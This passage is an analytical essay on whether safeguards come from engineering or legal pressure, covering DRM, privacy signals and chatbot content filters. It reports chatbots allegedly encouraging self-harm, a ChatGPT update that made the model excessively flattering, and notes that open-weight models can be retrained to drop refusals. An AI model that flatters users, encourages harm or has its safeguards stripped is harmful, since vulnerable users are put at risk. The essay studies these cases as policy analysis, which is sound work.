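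Legal action brought Napster to court 6 months after its launch, forced it to filter after 21 months and took it offline after 25. The first technical safeguard existed because of a court order, which supports the view that safeguards come only after legal pressure. The case also shows existing law working without a new statute. But the remedy was narrow. Users moved to other services, some of which had no central index that a court could order anyone to filter.

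### The Sony CDs

Some labels tried to add copy protection to CDs, which still had to play in ordinary machines. On 31 October 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich revealed that a Sony BMG music CD had put a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, on his computer. The rootkit was part of a copy-protection system called XCP that installed itself from the disc. Sony BMG had shipped XCP on more than 4.7 million CDs and a second system, MediaMax, on over 20 million.

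Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, found that XCP made computers easier to attack, and that MediaMax installed itself even when the user refused the licence agreement. Both systems secretly sent information about the user's listening back to the companies. The programs Sony BMG issued to remove the software also created serious security holes. General law dealt quickly with the harm these technical safeguards caused. Texas sued 21 days after the revelation, Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs, and a class action settlement in May 2006 gave buyers replacements and a choice of $7.50 with a free album or several free albums.

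Halderman and Felten blame incentives for much of this. The companies that wrote the locks were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and they gained from having their software on as many computers as possible. The label had far more to lose but probably didn't understand what it was buying. Halderman and Felten also doubt that the locks had much to do with online piracy, because a single unprotected copy was enough to supply a file-sharing network. Sony BMG's rules did not match copyright law. They let buyers burn three copies for friends, which the law could have forbidden, but stopped them from moving songs to an iPod, which was legal.

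### What the legal protection cost

The DMCA made the Sony problem harder to expose. J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found the flaws before Russinovich published, but EFF reports that he held back his warning for several weeks for fear of liability under the DMCA. His co-author Edward Felten had faced a similar problem. In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to test its new protection methods. After Felten's team succeeded, the industry warned that publishing the results could violate the DMCA. The team withdrew its paper from a conference in 2001 but published it later that year. According to EFF, even the White House's cybersecurity chief complained in 2002 that the law was discouraging research.

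The ban also blocks lawful uses. Copyright law lets people copy short extracts for purposes such as criticism and teaching, but a lock stops a film teacher as well as a pirate. Judge Kaplan acknowledged this tension but held that Congress had settled it by choosing a compromise. Companies have also used the DMCA against competitors. In 2003 the printer maker Lexmark obtained a court order against a chip that let other companies' toner cartridges work in its printers, although an appeals court overturned it the next year. EFF collects examples of misuse and doesn't count how often the law was used properly, so its cases show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

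Congress provided a way to correct the statute. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress can grant them. Security researchers were refused one in 2003 but got one for CDs with security flaws in November 2006, about a year after the Sony scandal. The exemptions are temporary, so people who need one have to keep asking for it. The process has become easier. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) covers 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Office plans to recommend renewing all but one, for repairing medical devices, which faces a full review.

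### The case for locks

Copyright owners argue that they would not have released digital films without protection. By the 2000 trial, studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD. The discs brought in about 35% of Warner Brothers' home video revenue, which was about 40% of the company's income from films, so the three-year-old format already produced roughly a seventh of its film income.

This shows that the studios made a lot of money with the lock, but not that they needed it. U.S. DVD sales kept growing for several years after DeCSS appeared. Defenders can say the broken lock still stopped ordinary buyers from copying, while critics can say most people would have bought the discs anyway, as they had bought unlocked CDs. The argument for locks is much stronger for rentals and subscriptions. A month of streaming costs about as much as one album, and without a lock a subscriber could download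 thousands of albums and cancel.

Labels found that they didn't need locks to sell individual songs. Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 with DRM on every song, and in February 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter against it. He pointed out that in 2006 labels had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs online and more than 20 billion unlocked ones on CD. Amazon began selling unlocked downloads that year, and by spring 2009 Apple had removed the locks from its music. The economist Laurina Zhang later compared albums before and after labels dropped DRM and found that sales rose by about 10%. The increase was larger for less popular albums, probably because sharing helped people discover them.

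### Cheap services and YouTube's filter

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers predicted that digital locks would not stop file sharing. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues argued that some users would always be able to copy popular works and pass them on. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price instead of adding security.

Later evidence mostly supports the claim that cheap legal services did the most to reduce illegal copying. When the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, Brett Danaher and colleagues found that piracy of them rose by about 11% compared with other networks' programmes, while DVD sales did not rise. Studies of Spotify also find that people who stream more music copy less of it illegally. American music revenue fell by about half after 1999 and returned to its old level,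 before adjusting for inflation, only in 2021, when most of it came from streaming. But laws aimed at users can also work. Danaher and colleagues studied France's 2009 law against repeat copiers, which began with warnings and could end in losing internet access, and found that song sales on iTunes rose over 20% more than in comparison countries. The claim about cheap services is plausible but unproven, because nobody has compared them with locks and lawsuits in a single study, and streaming services also use locks, which makes the effects hard to separate.

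YouTube took a different approach with Content ID, which it introduced in October 2007. Copyright owners supply reference files, YouTube compares each uploaded video with them, and the owner of a matching work can block the video, track it or take its advertising revenue. YouTube had promised such a system in September 2006, in a licensing deal with Warner Music, six months before the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Fear of copyright suits probably helped to bring about the Warner deal, though YouTube also wanted the music. Viacom lost twice in the trial court and settled in March 2014, more than six years after Content ID began.

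YouTube has paid copyright owners far more through Content ID than most lawsuits could. The total reached $2 billion by July 2016 (Fortune, 2016), and Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* puts it at over $9 billion by December 2022. In the second half of 2023, owners chose to earn money from more than 90% of matches instead of blocking the video. Content ID handled 2.5 billion claims in 2025 (Van der Sar, 2026).

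Mistakes by YouTube's Content ID system hurt uploaders. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims but won over 65% of those disputes, because the claimant either gave up or didn't reply in time. There were more than a billion claims, so if uploaders disputed even 0.5% of them, they won over three million disputes. Disputes may be rare because most claims are right, or because many uploaders don't think a dispute is worth the trouble.

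Content ID has lasted partly because it runs on YouTube's computers, where uploaders can't take it apart and YouTube can improve it at any time. Sony BMG, by contrast, could not change the copy protection on CDs it had already sold.

### Safeguards on equipment the user controls

AI companies face the same difference. They can update the filters on a chatbot they host, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A DVD player at least hides its keys, but an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the downloaded file, so a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing and then publish the altered version. As with popular films, the developer of a widely downloaded model should expect someone to remove its safeguards. Watermarks on AI-generated files have a related weakness, because the person holding the file can alter it.

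Existing law on tampering does little to help. Researchers who test AI systems for bias and other flaws asked for an exemption from section 1201, because they often have to get around a system's safeguards. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption as unnecessary because, on the evidence it had, the researchers were not breaking the kind of lock the statute protects. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, this finding covers prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, new accounts opened after a ban, and ways around limits on use. The Center welcomed the finding but noted that researchers still have no guaranteed protection from other anti-hacking laws.

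The Office considered only AI systems that companies run as online services. It found that those companies could obstruct researchers without relying on section 1201, for instance by suspending their accounts. The law probably offers even less protection to the safeguards in open-weight models. Section 1201 covers only tampering without the copyright owner's permission, and many open-weight licences allow users to modify the model. The Office also noted that nobody has settled whether copyright protects AI models.

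A legislature could ban people from distributing models with their safeguards removed. The DVD cases suggest that this would keep altered models out of well-known companies' products and off some large hosting sites, but would not stop an anonymous person from posting one elsewhere. The ban could reduce casual misuse, such as harassment by people who would not go looking for an altered model. It would do much less against someone determined to build a weapon, who needs only one copy. It would need a permanent exemption for safety testing from the start, because researchers waited eight years after the DMCA for an exemption covering flawed CDs. For the most dangerous abilities, developers would do better to keep the model on their own servers or leave the relevant material out of the training data, although a user with enough data and computing power might be able to train it back in.

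## Privacy by design: from research to legal duty

Film studios adopted digital locks quickly because they were protecting their own income. Websites have the opposite incentive with privacy, because they earn money by letting advertising companies follow their visitors, who usually can't see it happening. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research showing that advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers can't recognise the person viewing the page. If the externality argument is right, we would expect companies to leave methods for protecting privacy unused for years after researchers invent them.

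A privacy-enhancing technology limits how much personal data a system collects or reveals, or makes the data harder to connect to a person. Privacy by design is the broader idea that organisations should build privacy into a system from the start. Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed the idea in the 1990s and later set out seven principles. Under these, designers should prevent problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the system, preserve full functionality, protect data until its destruction, keep practices open to inspection, and put users' interests first. In *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian treats privacy-enhancing technologies as only one ingredient, alongside others such as qualified leadership.

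The functionality principle is that privacy need not come at the expense of anything else. This is often true of a hospital database, but it is much harder to believe of a website that stands to lose half the price of its advertising.

### Methods that existed

In 1981 the American cryptographer David Chaum described a way to send email without revealing who was writing to whom. A message passes through several computers, each of which removes a layer of encryption and forwards messages in a different order. Chaum then devised the blind signature, which lets a bank certify a digital coin without seeing its serial number. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank recognises its own signature but can't tell which customer withdrew the coin. Chaum's company, DigiCash, signed up only a handful of banks and went bankrupt in 1998. Shops and customers already had payment cards, which record every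 purchase. Chaum's email idea was more successful and influenced Tor, a network that hides what its users visit online.

Differential privacy dates from a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues. A published statistic is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data barely changes the chance of getting any particular result. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

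A survey technique from the 1960s shows how noise can protect people. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. About 250 people should say "yes" at random. If 350 people say "yes", the other 100 are among the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the group have shoplifted.

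A single "yes" proves little, because a shoplifter gives that answer 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. Differential privacy limits the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 3 here. A lower ratio gives more privacy but needs more noise. Even at a ratio of 3, the typical error is about 3 percentage points, more than twice that of an ordinary survey of the same size with honest answers.

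Google began using differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014 and Apple in iPhones in 2016, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. No law required Google or Apple to adopt it, but it let them gather usage statistics that customers might otherwise have resented. WhatsApp encrypted the messages of about a billion users in 2016, also without a legal requirement. These cases show that companies voluntarily adopt privacy methods when they fit their business, but differential privacy doesn't help an advertiser who wants to know about one particular person.

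Article 25 of the GDPR made privacy by design a legal duty in the EU. Legislators passed the regulation in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, 37 years after Chaum's paper. Organisations must build in "appropriate" protective measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, they may process only the personal data they need for each purpose. The article does not require any particular technology.

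### Do Not Track

A typical news page loads code from many advertising companies. Each company can store a cookie, a small file containing an identification number, in the visitor's browser. It can then recognise that number on every other site that carries its code, and over time it learns what the person reads and buys.

In 2007 campaigners asked the FTC to create a Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. The FTC never did, but in July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a browser add-on that sent websites a signal instead. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) reports that the first prototype took Stamm only a few minutes. Firefox added the signal in January 2011, and the other main browsers had followed by November 2012.

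Advertisers did not have to obey the Do Not Track signal. A California law required websites to disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by announcing that it ignored the signal. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a group to agree on what the signal meant. Advertisers resisted, and Microsoft gave them an argument in May 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the signal by default. The signal was supposed to express a user's deliberate choice, so some engineers felt justified in discarding it when it came from that browser.

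A few large sites honoured Do Not Track, but Twitter stopped in 2017 and Reddit also stopped. On 17 January 2019 the W3C closed the group working on the standard, and Jia (2019) explained in the announcement that adoption "has not proceeded". According to a survey that Hoyt cites, about 23% of American adults had the signal switched on at the time, so public indifference doesn't explain the failure.

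### Global Privacy Control

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020 and gave people the right to stop businesses selling their personal information. That August, regulations required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid request to stop these sales. A group of researchers, browser makers and publishers announced such a signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), in October 2020, two months after the legal duty began.

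| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| First appeared | July 2009 | October 2020 |
| What the browser sends | "DNT: 1" | "Sec-GPC: 1" |
| Duty on websites in California | Disclose how they respond | Stop selling or sharing the visitor's data |
| First penalty for ignoring it | None | August 2022 |
| What became of it | W3C group closed in January 2019 | California browsers must offer an opt-out signal from January 2027 |

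The cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay the first penalty, $1.2 million. According to the California Attorney General, outside companies could see what Sephora's customers put in their shopping baskets, including prenatal vitamins, and Sephora did not act on opt-out signals. The settlement came 22 months after GPC launched.

The comparison isn't a perfect experiment, because concern about online tracking had grown by 2020 and GPC asks for less than Do Not Track did, since a site may still follow visitors for its own purposes. But the clearer definition came partly from the law. The W3C's group had argued for years about what "tracking" meant, whereas California's legislators defined a sale and could penalise anyone who ignored their definition.

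Legal force has improved compliance without making it general. One study found that only 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, later visited 11,708 sites with the signal switched on. They checked whether each site changed the codes that tell its advertising partners a visitor has opted out. Among sites that appeared to sell data and used at least one of the codes, 44% did so consistently in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. These sites were only about a third of all apparent sellers, so they confirmed an opt-out at only about 15% of apparent sellers and could not tell what the rest did. The two studies' methods differ too much to show how far compliance has risen since 2022.

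A 2026 audit by the privacy firm webXray was more critical. According to CalMatters (2026), the firm visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address and found that Google continued to track visitors despite the signal in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies serve operational purposes. WebXray also has an interest in finding violations because it sells its tool to lawyers looking for them. A cookie doesn't prove that a company sold anyone's data, but the results make it hard to believe that most sites comply fully.

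One likely reason is that enforcement was slow to begin. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 briefing for California's privacy regulator, lists five examples of GPC cases, with none between Sephora in August 2022 and the health publisher Healthline in July 2025. Cases have since become frequent. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, and in November the regulator announced a $2.975 million fine for FedEx. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes another case, in which investigators saw the vehicle maker Polaris's "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracking tool.

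Most of these fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, roughly 0.02% of its annual revenue. The order against the clothing retailer Filson may worry other companies more. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports that Filson must stop using Californians' devices to pass their data to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies with the law.

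California will also require every browser to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027, under the Opt Me Out Act, which the governor signed in October 2025. Firefox and Brave already offered GPC voluntarily, but Google, which depends on advertising, had not built it into Chrome, by far the most popular browser. Users will still have to switch the signal on. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* found that 94% of survey participants said they would, but people often leave settings alone even when they say they will change them. As with Ford's optional seat belts, few people may choose a safeguard that isn't standard.

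On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) formally proposed another rule, which would require businesses to honour the browser signal before they deploy tracking technology used for selling or sharing data. The software that records a visitor's privacy choices often loads after the trackers have started collecting data. The signal arrives with the first request, so a site can decide not to load the trackers at all. Do Not Track also arrived with the first request, which is further evidence that engineering wasn't the obstacle.

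### What the GDPR changed

Europe's rules set the opposite default, requiring websites to obtain consent before most tracking. To measure what happened when the GDPR took effect, Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. On each visit, they recorded which outside companies' technology the site loaded, such as advertising and audience measurement tools.

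A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these vendors. Three quarters of the fall happened within two days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. Use of advertising vendors fell the most, by 24%. But by the end of 2018, overall vendor use had returned to its earlier level, and use of advertising vendors was down by only 6%. Sites had also tended to keep the largest vendors, such as Google and Facebook, which made the market 17% more concentrated, but this effect faded too.

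The rebound doesn't necessarily mean that websites returned to their old practices. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so without the GDPR it might have been even higher by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to test this.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared publishers the GDPR covered with publishers it did not. The average number of trackers per publisher rose from 16.6 to 22.8 in the covered group and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the comparison group. If both averages would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the GDPR prevented about four trackers per publisher. This assumption is shaky, because the comparison group started much lower and may have been catching up.

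Comparing places with different laws avoids the problem of growth over time. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited the same 743 websites from eight locations at the same time. In Chrome, before any click on a consent banner, sites averaged 9.3 advertising and tracking domains when visited from France and 48.5 when visited from Ohio. After visitors accepted everything, the averages were 33.9 and 56.2.

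Much of the protection therefore depends on what people click, and 72% accepted in an earlier user study. If the others ignored the banner, a French visitor would encounter about 27 tracking domains on average and an Ohio visitor about 54. By this rough estimate, European law halves the exposure, although French and American visitors may also differ in their value to advertisers. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) similarly found, with another method, that 525 globally popular sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from EU countries.

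Prasad and colleagues also measured what a technical safeguard could do without European law. In Ohio, the privacy-focused browser Brave contacted 31% fewer tracking domains than Chrome after the user accepted everything. Under the same conditions, Chrome contacted 40% fewer in France than in Ohio. The two effects are similar in size, but Brave has about 1% of the desktop browser market, while the law covers everyone in France.

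None of these studies isolates the effect of Article 25. Most of the difference probably comes from the duty to obtain consent for cookies, which an older EU directive imposes and the GDPR made stricter. The studies are good evidence that privacy law changes what companies do, but they provide little evidence on whether a general duty to design for privacy does.

### Apple's tracking prompt

The most effective measure against tracking in phone apps came from a company, Apple. Since 26 April 2021, with iOS 14.5, it has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros in place of the identifier advertisers used to recognise the phone. Most users seem to refuse, although estimates vary. In February 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, expected Apple's changes to cost it about $10 billion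 in revenue that year.

No statute required Apple's prompt. European apps had needed consent for this kind of tracking for years, but many tracked people without it. Regulators had pursued the requirement case by case, while Apple enforced it on every iPhone. The effect was partial. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps from the UK App Store before and after the change and found about the same number of tracking tools inside them. They also found a few apps that identified phones in other ways.

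Apple's success partly fits the externality argument, because the cost fell mainly on other companies. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services and could advertise its phones as private. Google, whose incentives were different, announced in January 2020 that Chrome would phase out the cookies that let outside companies follow people between sites. It postponed the change repeatedly and abandoned it in 2024. Britain's competition regulator had also worried that the plan would strengthen Google's own advertising business.

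Apple's rivals made a similar complaint. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's fined it about €98 million that December. The French authority accepted the prompt's aim but objected that users often had to confirm their consent twice for other companies' apps, while Apple treated its own advertising more leniently. Apple defended the prompt as a protection for its users. As with Gmail's rules for senders, no legislature had approved the prompt, and competition authorities took almost four years to impose a penalty.

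### How regulators have used Article 25

Supporters of engineering can reply that legal duties don't achieve much either, and the GDPR's first years offer some support for this. Johnson and colleagues report that regulators issued few fines in 2018, and that 21 of 30 national authorities later said in a survey that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. France issued its first large cookie fines in December 2020, against Google and Amazon, under cookie rules that predate the GDPR.

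Regulators have been slow to enforce Article 25. Romania's €130,000 fine against a bank in June 2019 was among the earliest. In November 2022, 54 months after the article took effect, Ireland fined Meta €265 million because Facebook's design had let outsiders collect the details of hundreds of millions of users. Ireland fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for making children's accounts public by default, and fined Meta another €251 million in December 2024 over a data breach, mostly under Article 25. Italy's order against ChatGPT cited the article among other provisions. The Irish fines were large, so criticism that enforcement is weak applies more fairly to its speed and frequency than to the size of the fines.

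By comparison, Yu and colleagues count 833 EU fines by March 2026, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Breaches of Article 25 also carry a lower maximum fine, 2% of a company's worldwide turnover instead of 4%.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. To prove a breach of Article 25, a regulator has to show what an appropriate design would have been, given the cost and the state of the art, and often needs access to the company's internal systems. Anyone can test compliance with GPC by visiting a website with the signal switched on and watching which trackers load. The test isn't conclusive, as the dispute over webXray's audit shows, but it gives regulators an easy way to identify possible violators.

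The European Commission has proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR, which would add browser signals to EU law. In August 2026, Zimmeck and colleagues described the proposal's future as uncertain.

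## Content filters: from web blocking software to chatbots

Websites earn money by tracking visitors, so most safeguards against tracking came only after a law or action by Apple. Parents, however, will pay for software that keeps pornography away from their children, and companies were selling it soon after families began going online. Chatbot makers launched their products with some filters but added others only after a family had sued.

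### Web filters for children

SurfWatch, one of the first commercial web filters, went on sale in May 1995. It blocked any address on its list of sexual sites. In February 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to display indecent material online where children could see it. A federal judge blocked the indecency ban a week after the president signed the act. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in June 1997 because it would have suppressed much speech that adults have a right to. The justices noted that parents would soon have reasonably effective filtering software, so a technical safeguard helped to defeat the statute.

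Section 230 of the same Act protected companies that block objectionable material in good faith. In May 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened what users wrote. Section 230 removed this liability.

Congress first required filters in December 2000, 67 months after SurfWatch appeared. The Children's Internet Protection Act made them a condition of certain federal funds for schools and libraries. The Supreme Court upheld the library rules in June 2003, partly because librarians could switch the filter off for an adult who asked.

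A 2002 Kaiser Family Foundation study tested filtering products that schools and libraries used, and measured how often they wrongly blocked health sites. At the least restrictive settings, the products blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At the strictest, they blocked only slightly more pornographic sites (91%) but far more health sites (24%).

### How chatbot filters work

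A web filter can check an address against a list, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. Companies therefore use several safeguards, since one may catch what another misses.

1. The developer trains the model to refuse. People rate draft answers, and training adjusts the model to produce highly rated answers more often. The result is a strong tendency, which can fail on an unusual request or late in a long conversation.
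2. Classifiers check the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. A classifier is a separate model that scores a text for, say, self-harm or sexual content. If the score exceeds a threshold, the company can block the text, replace the reply or record the event. A lower threshold catches more harmful text and blocks more innocent text.
3. The service estimates the user's age and applies stricter settings to children. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth. OpenAI's system also uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when someone is active.
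4. The service directs a person in danger to a crisis line, or alerts a human reviewer, a parent or the emergency services.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, also uses classifiers. Its guidelines, as ConductAtlas quotes them, describe "additional and more conservative classifiers" and a narrower choice of characters for users under 18.

Escalation is difficult because few users are in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of them (about 142) and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (about 499). Nearly four in five of the people it flags would not be planning suicide. A message about a crisis line does those people little harm, but a call to their parents or the police might, so companies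 have reason to have a person review flagged conversations before anyone makes that call.

### Filters present at launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with refusal training and a classifier that blocked or warned about some kinds of content. The company told users to expect the classifier to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. No lawsuit had forced OpenAI to add these filters. Developers had already seen how embarrassing an unfiltered chatbot could be in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist messages. Character.AI also filtered sexual content early on, although many of its users petitioned against the filter.

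Some safeguards have preceded the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Most such risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

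When ChatGPT launched, its filters mainly dealt with single requests whose answers would look terrible in a screenshot. OpenAI had no reliable way to recognise a child, no parental controls, and no way to alert anyone about a user in crisis. These missing safeguards protect people in long private conversations that outsiders rarely see, and the company had less to gain from them.

### Character.AI

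Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed Character.AI's technology. She relied on existing law, including wrongful death and negligence.

| Date | Event | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | |
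| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; the company announces safety changes | Same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, days after a second suit | 51 days |
| March 2025 | Activity reports for parents | 5 months |
| 25 November 2025 | Open-ended chat ends for under-18s | 13 months |
| 7 January 2026 | Court filing shows a settlement | 14 months |
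| 12 October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy | Almost 24 months |

The October 2024 changes included a message pointing users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. Futurism reporters then tested the site's suicide-focused chatbots and found that the message rarely appeared, even when the reporters explicitly and urgently declared suicidal intent. Little had changed weeks later.

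The teenage model applied stricter limits, especially on romantic content, and BOOM's *Character.AI Rolls Out Teen-Focused Safety Features Following Lawsuit Allegations* reports that minors could no longer edit a chatbot's replies. However, users still reported their own ages, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, so a child who gave a false date of birth got the adult version.

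Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes an unredacted version of the complaint, which includes chatbot replies from 2025, after the model for teenagers was introduced. In a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, a user reported that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and urged suicide. These are allegations, and it isn't clear how all the conversations came about or how old every user was. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour that October, but one reporter's test can't show how the service behaved a year earlier.

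In October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for minors, with a two-hour daily limit until the ban took effect. About 10% of its 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The settlement covered Garcia's case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know how much compensation the families received. Neither company admitted liability.

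### OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's classifier flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nobody intervened and the conversations continued. If this is right, OpenAI's system was much better at detecting the risk than at escalating it.

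OpenAI denied responsibility in its court response that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give a harmful answer in another.

| Date | Event | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT launches with refusals and a classifier | |
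| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks | 22 days before |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI says it will add parental controls | Same day |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls arrive | 34 days |
| January 2026 | Age prediction begins its wide release | 5 months |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, on by default for users the system places under 18 | Almost 12 months |

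The parental controls require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts, so, like Ford's optional seat belts, they protect only people who choose them. Age prediction goes further because OpenAI applies it without waiting for a parent to act. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that limits content on self-harm, eating disorders and violence, bars romantic language, and notifies parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI introduced this version almost 45 months after launching ChatGPT.

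### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on companion chatbots, the first in the United States, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person.

California's governor signed a broader law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, less than nine months after its introduction. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires chatbot operators to have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for them. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the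 day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage certain harms.

Character.AI and OpenAI had crisis messages before these laws applied. The laws mattered more for smaller companies that no family had sued and for future victims, who gained a clearer claim. They came quickly by legislative standards. California's took effect a little over 14 months after Garcia sued.

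In 2026 several states also relied on older law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying without basis that its products were safe, and they also make claims about children's data (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A prosecutor can bring such a case without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, and many earlier private cases now proceed together in California.

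### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The sequence strongly suggests that legal pressure mattered, but the dates alone can't prove it. Character.AI must have started work on its October 2024 changes before the lawsuit arrived, because nobody can build and test a set of safety features in a day. Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, summarises the company's claim that it had invested heavily in safety over the previous six months, a period that began after Setzer's death and before his mother sued. The lawsuit may have determined the date of the announcement more than the work behind it.

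The model for teenagers is better evidence. *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (Axios, 2024) reports that the company said it had developed the model in the past month, so most of the work came after Garcia sued. The product had been open to the public for almost 27 months by then. If a month was enough to build the model, engineering difficulty does not explain why the company had not built one in the previous two years.

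A lawsuit over a death threatens the company with damages and also publicizes the death. Publicity alone sometimes prompts a company to change its product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within four days of release, after users complained that it made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on the app Chai, and the app's makers added a crisis message soon afterwards. Both changes cost the companies little, and neither followed a lawsuit.

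Character.AI risked losing about a tenth of its users by ending open-ended chat for minors. It attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and the views of safety experts and parents, but did not mention the lawsuits that several families had filed by then. That September, the Federal Trade Commission had also ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. California had just enacted SB 243, and two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Because so many pressures came in just under seven weeks, it is impossible to tell from the timeline which one was decisive. But the company's ban went further than SB 243 required.

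Comparing jurisdictions does not help explain why Character.AI restricted teenagers, because the company did not limit the restrictions to places where it faced legal risk. Australia's eSafety Commissioner also records that Character.AI ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025. OpenAI released its teenage safeguards well beyond California. A trial might have revealed Character.AI's reasons through internal messages, but the company's settlement ended Garcia's case before one took place.

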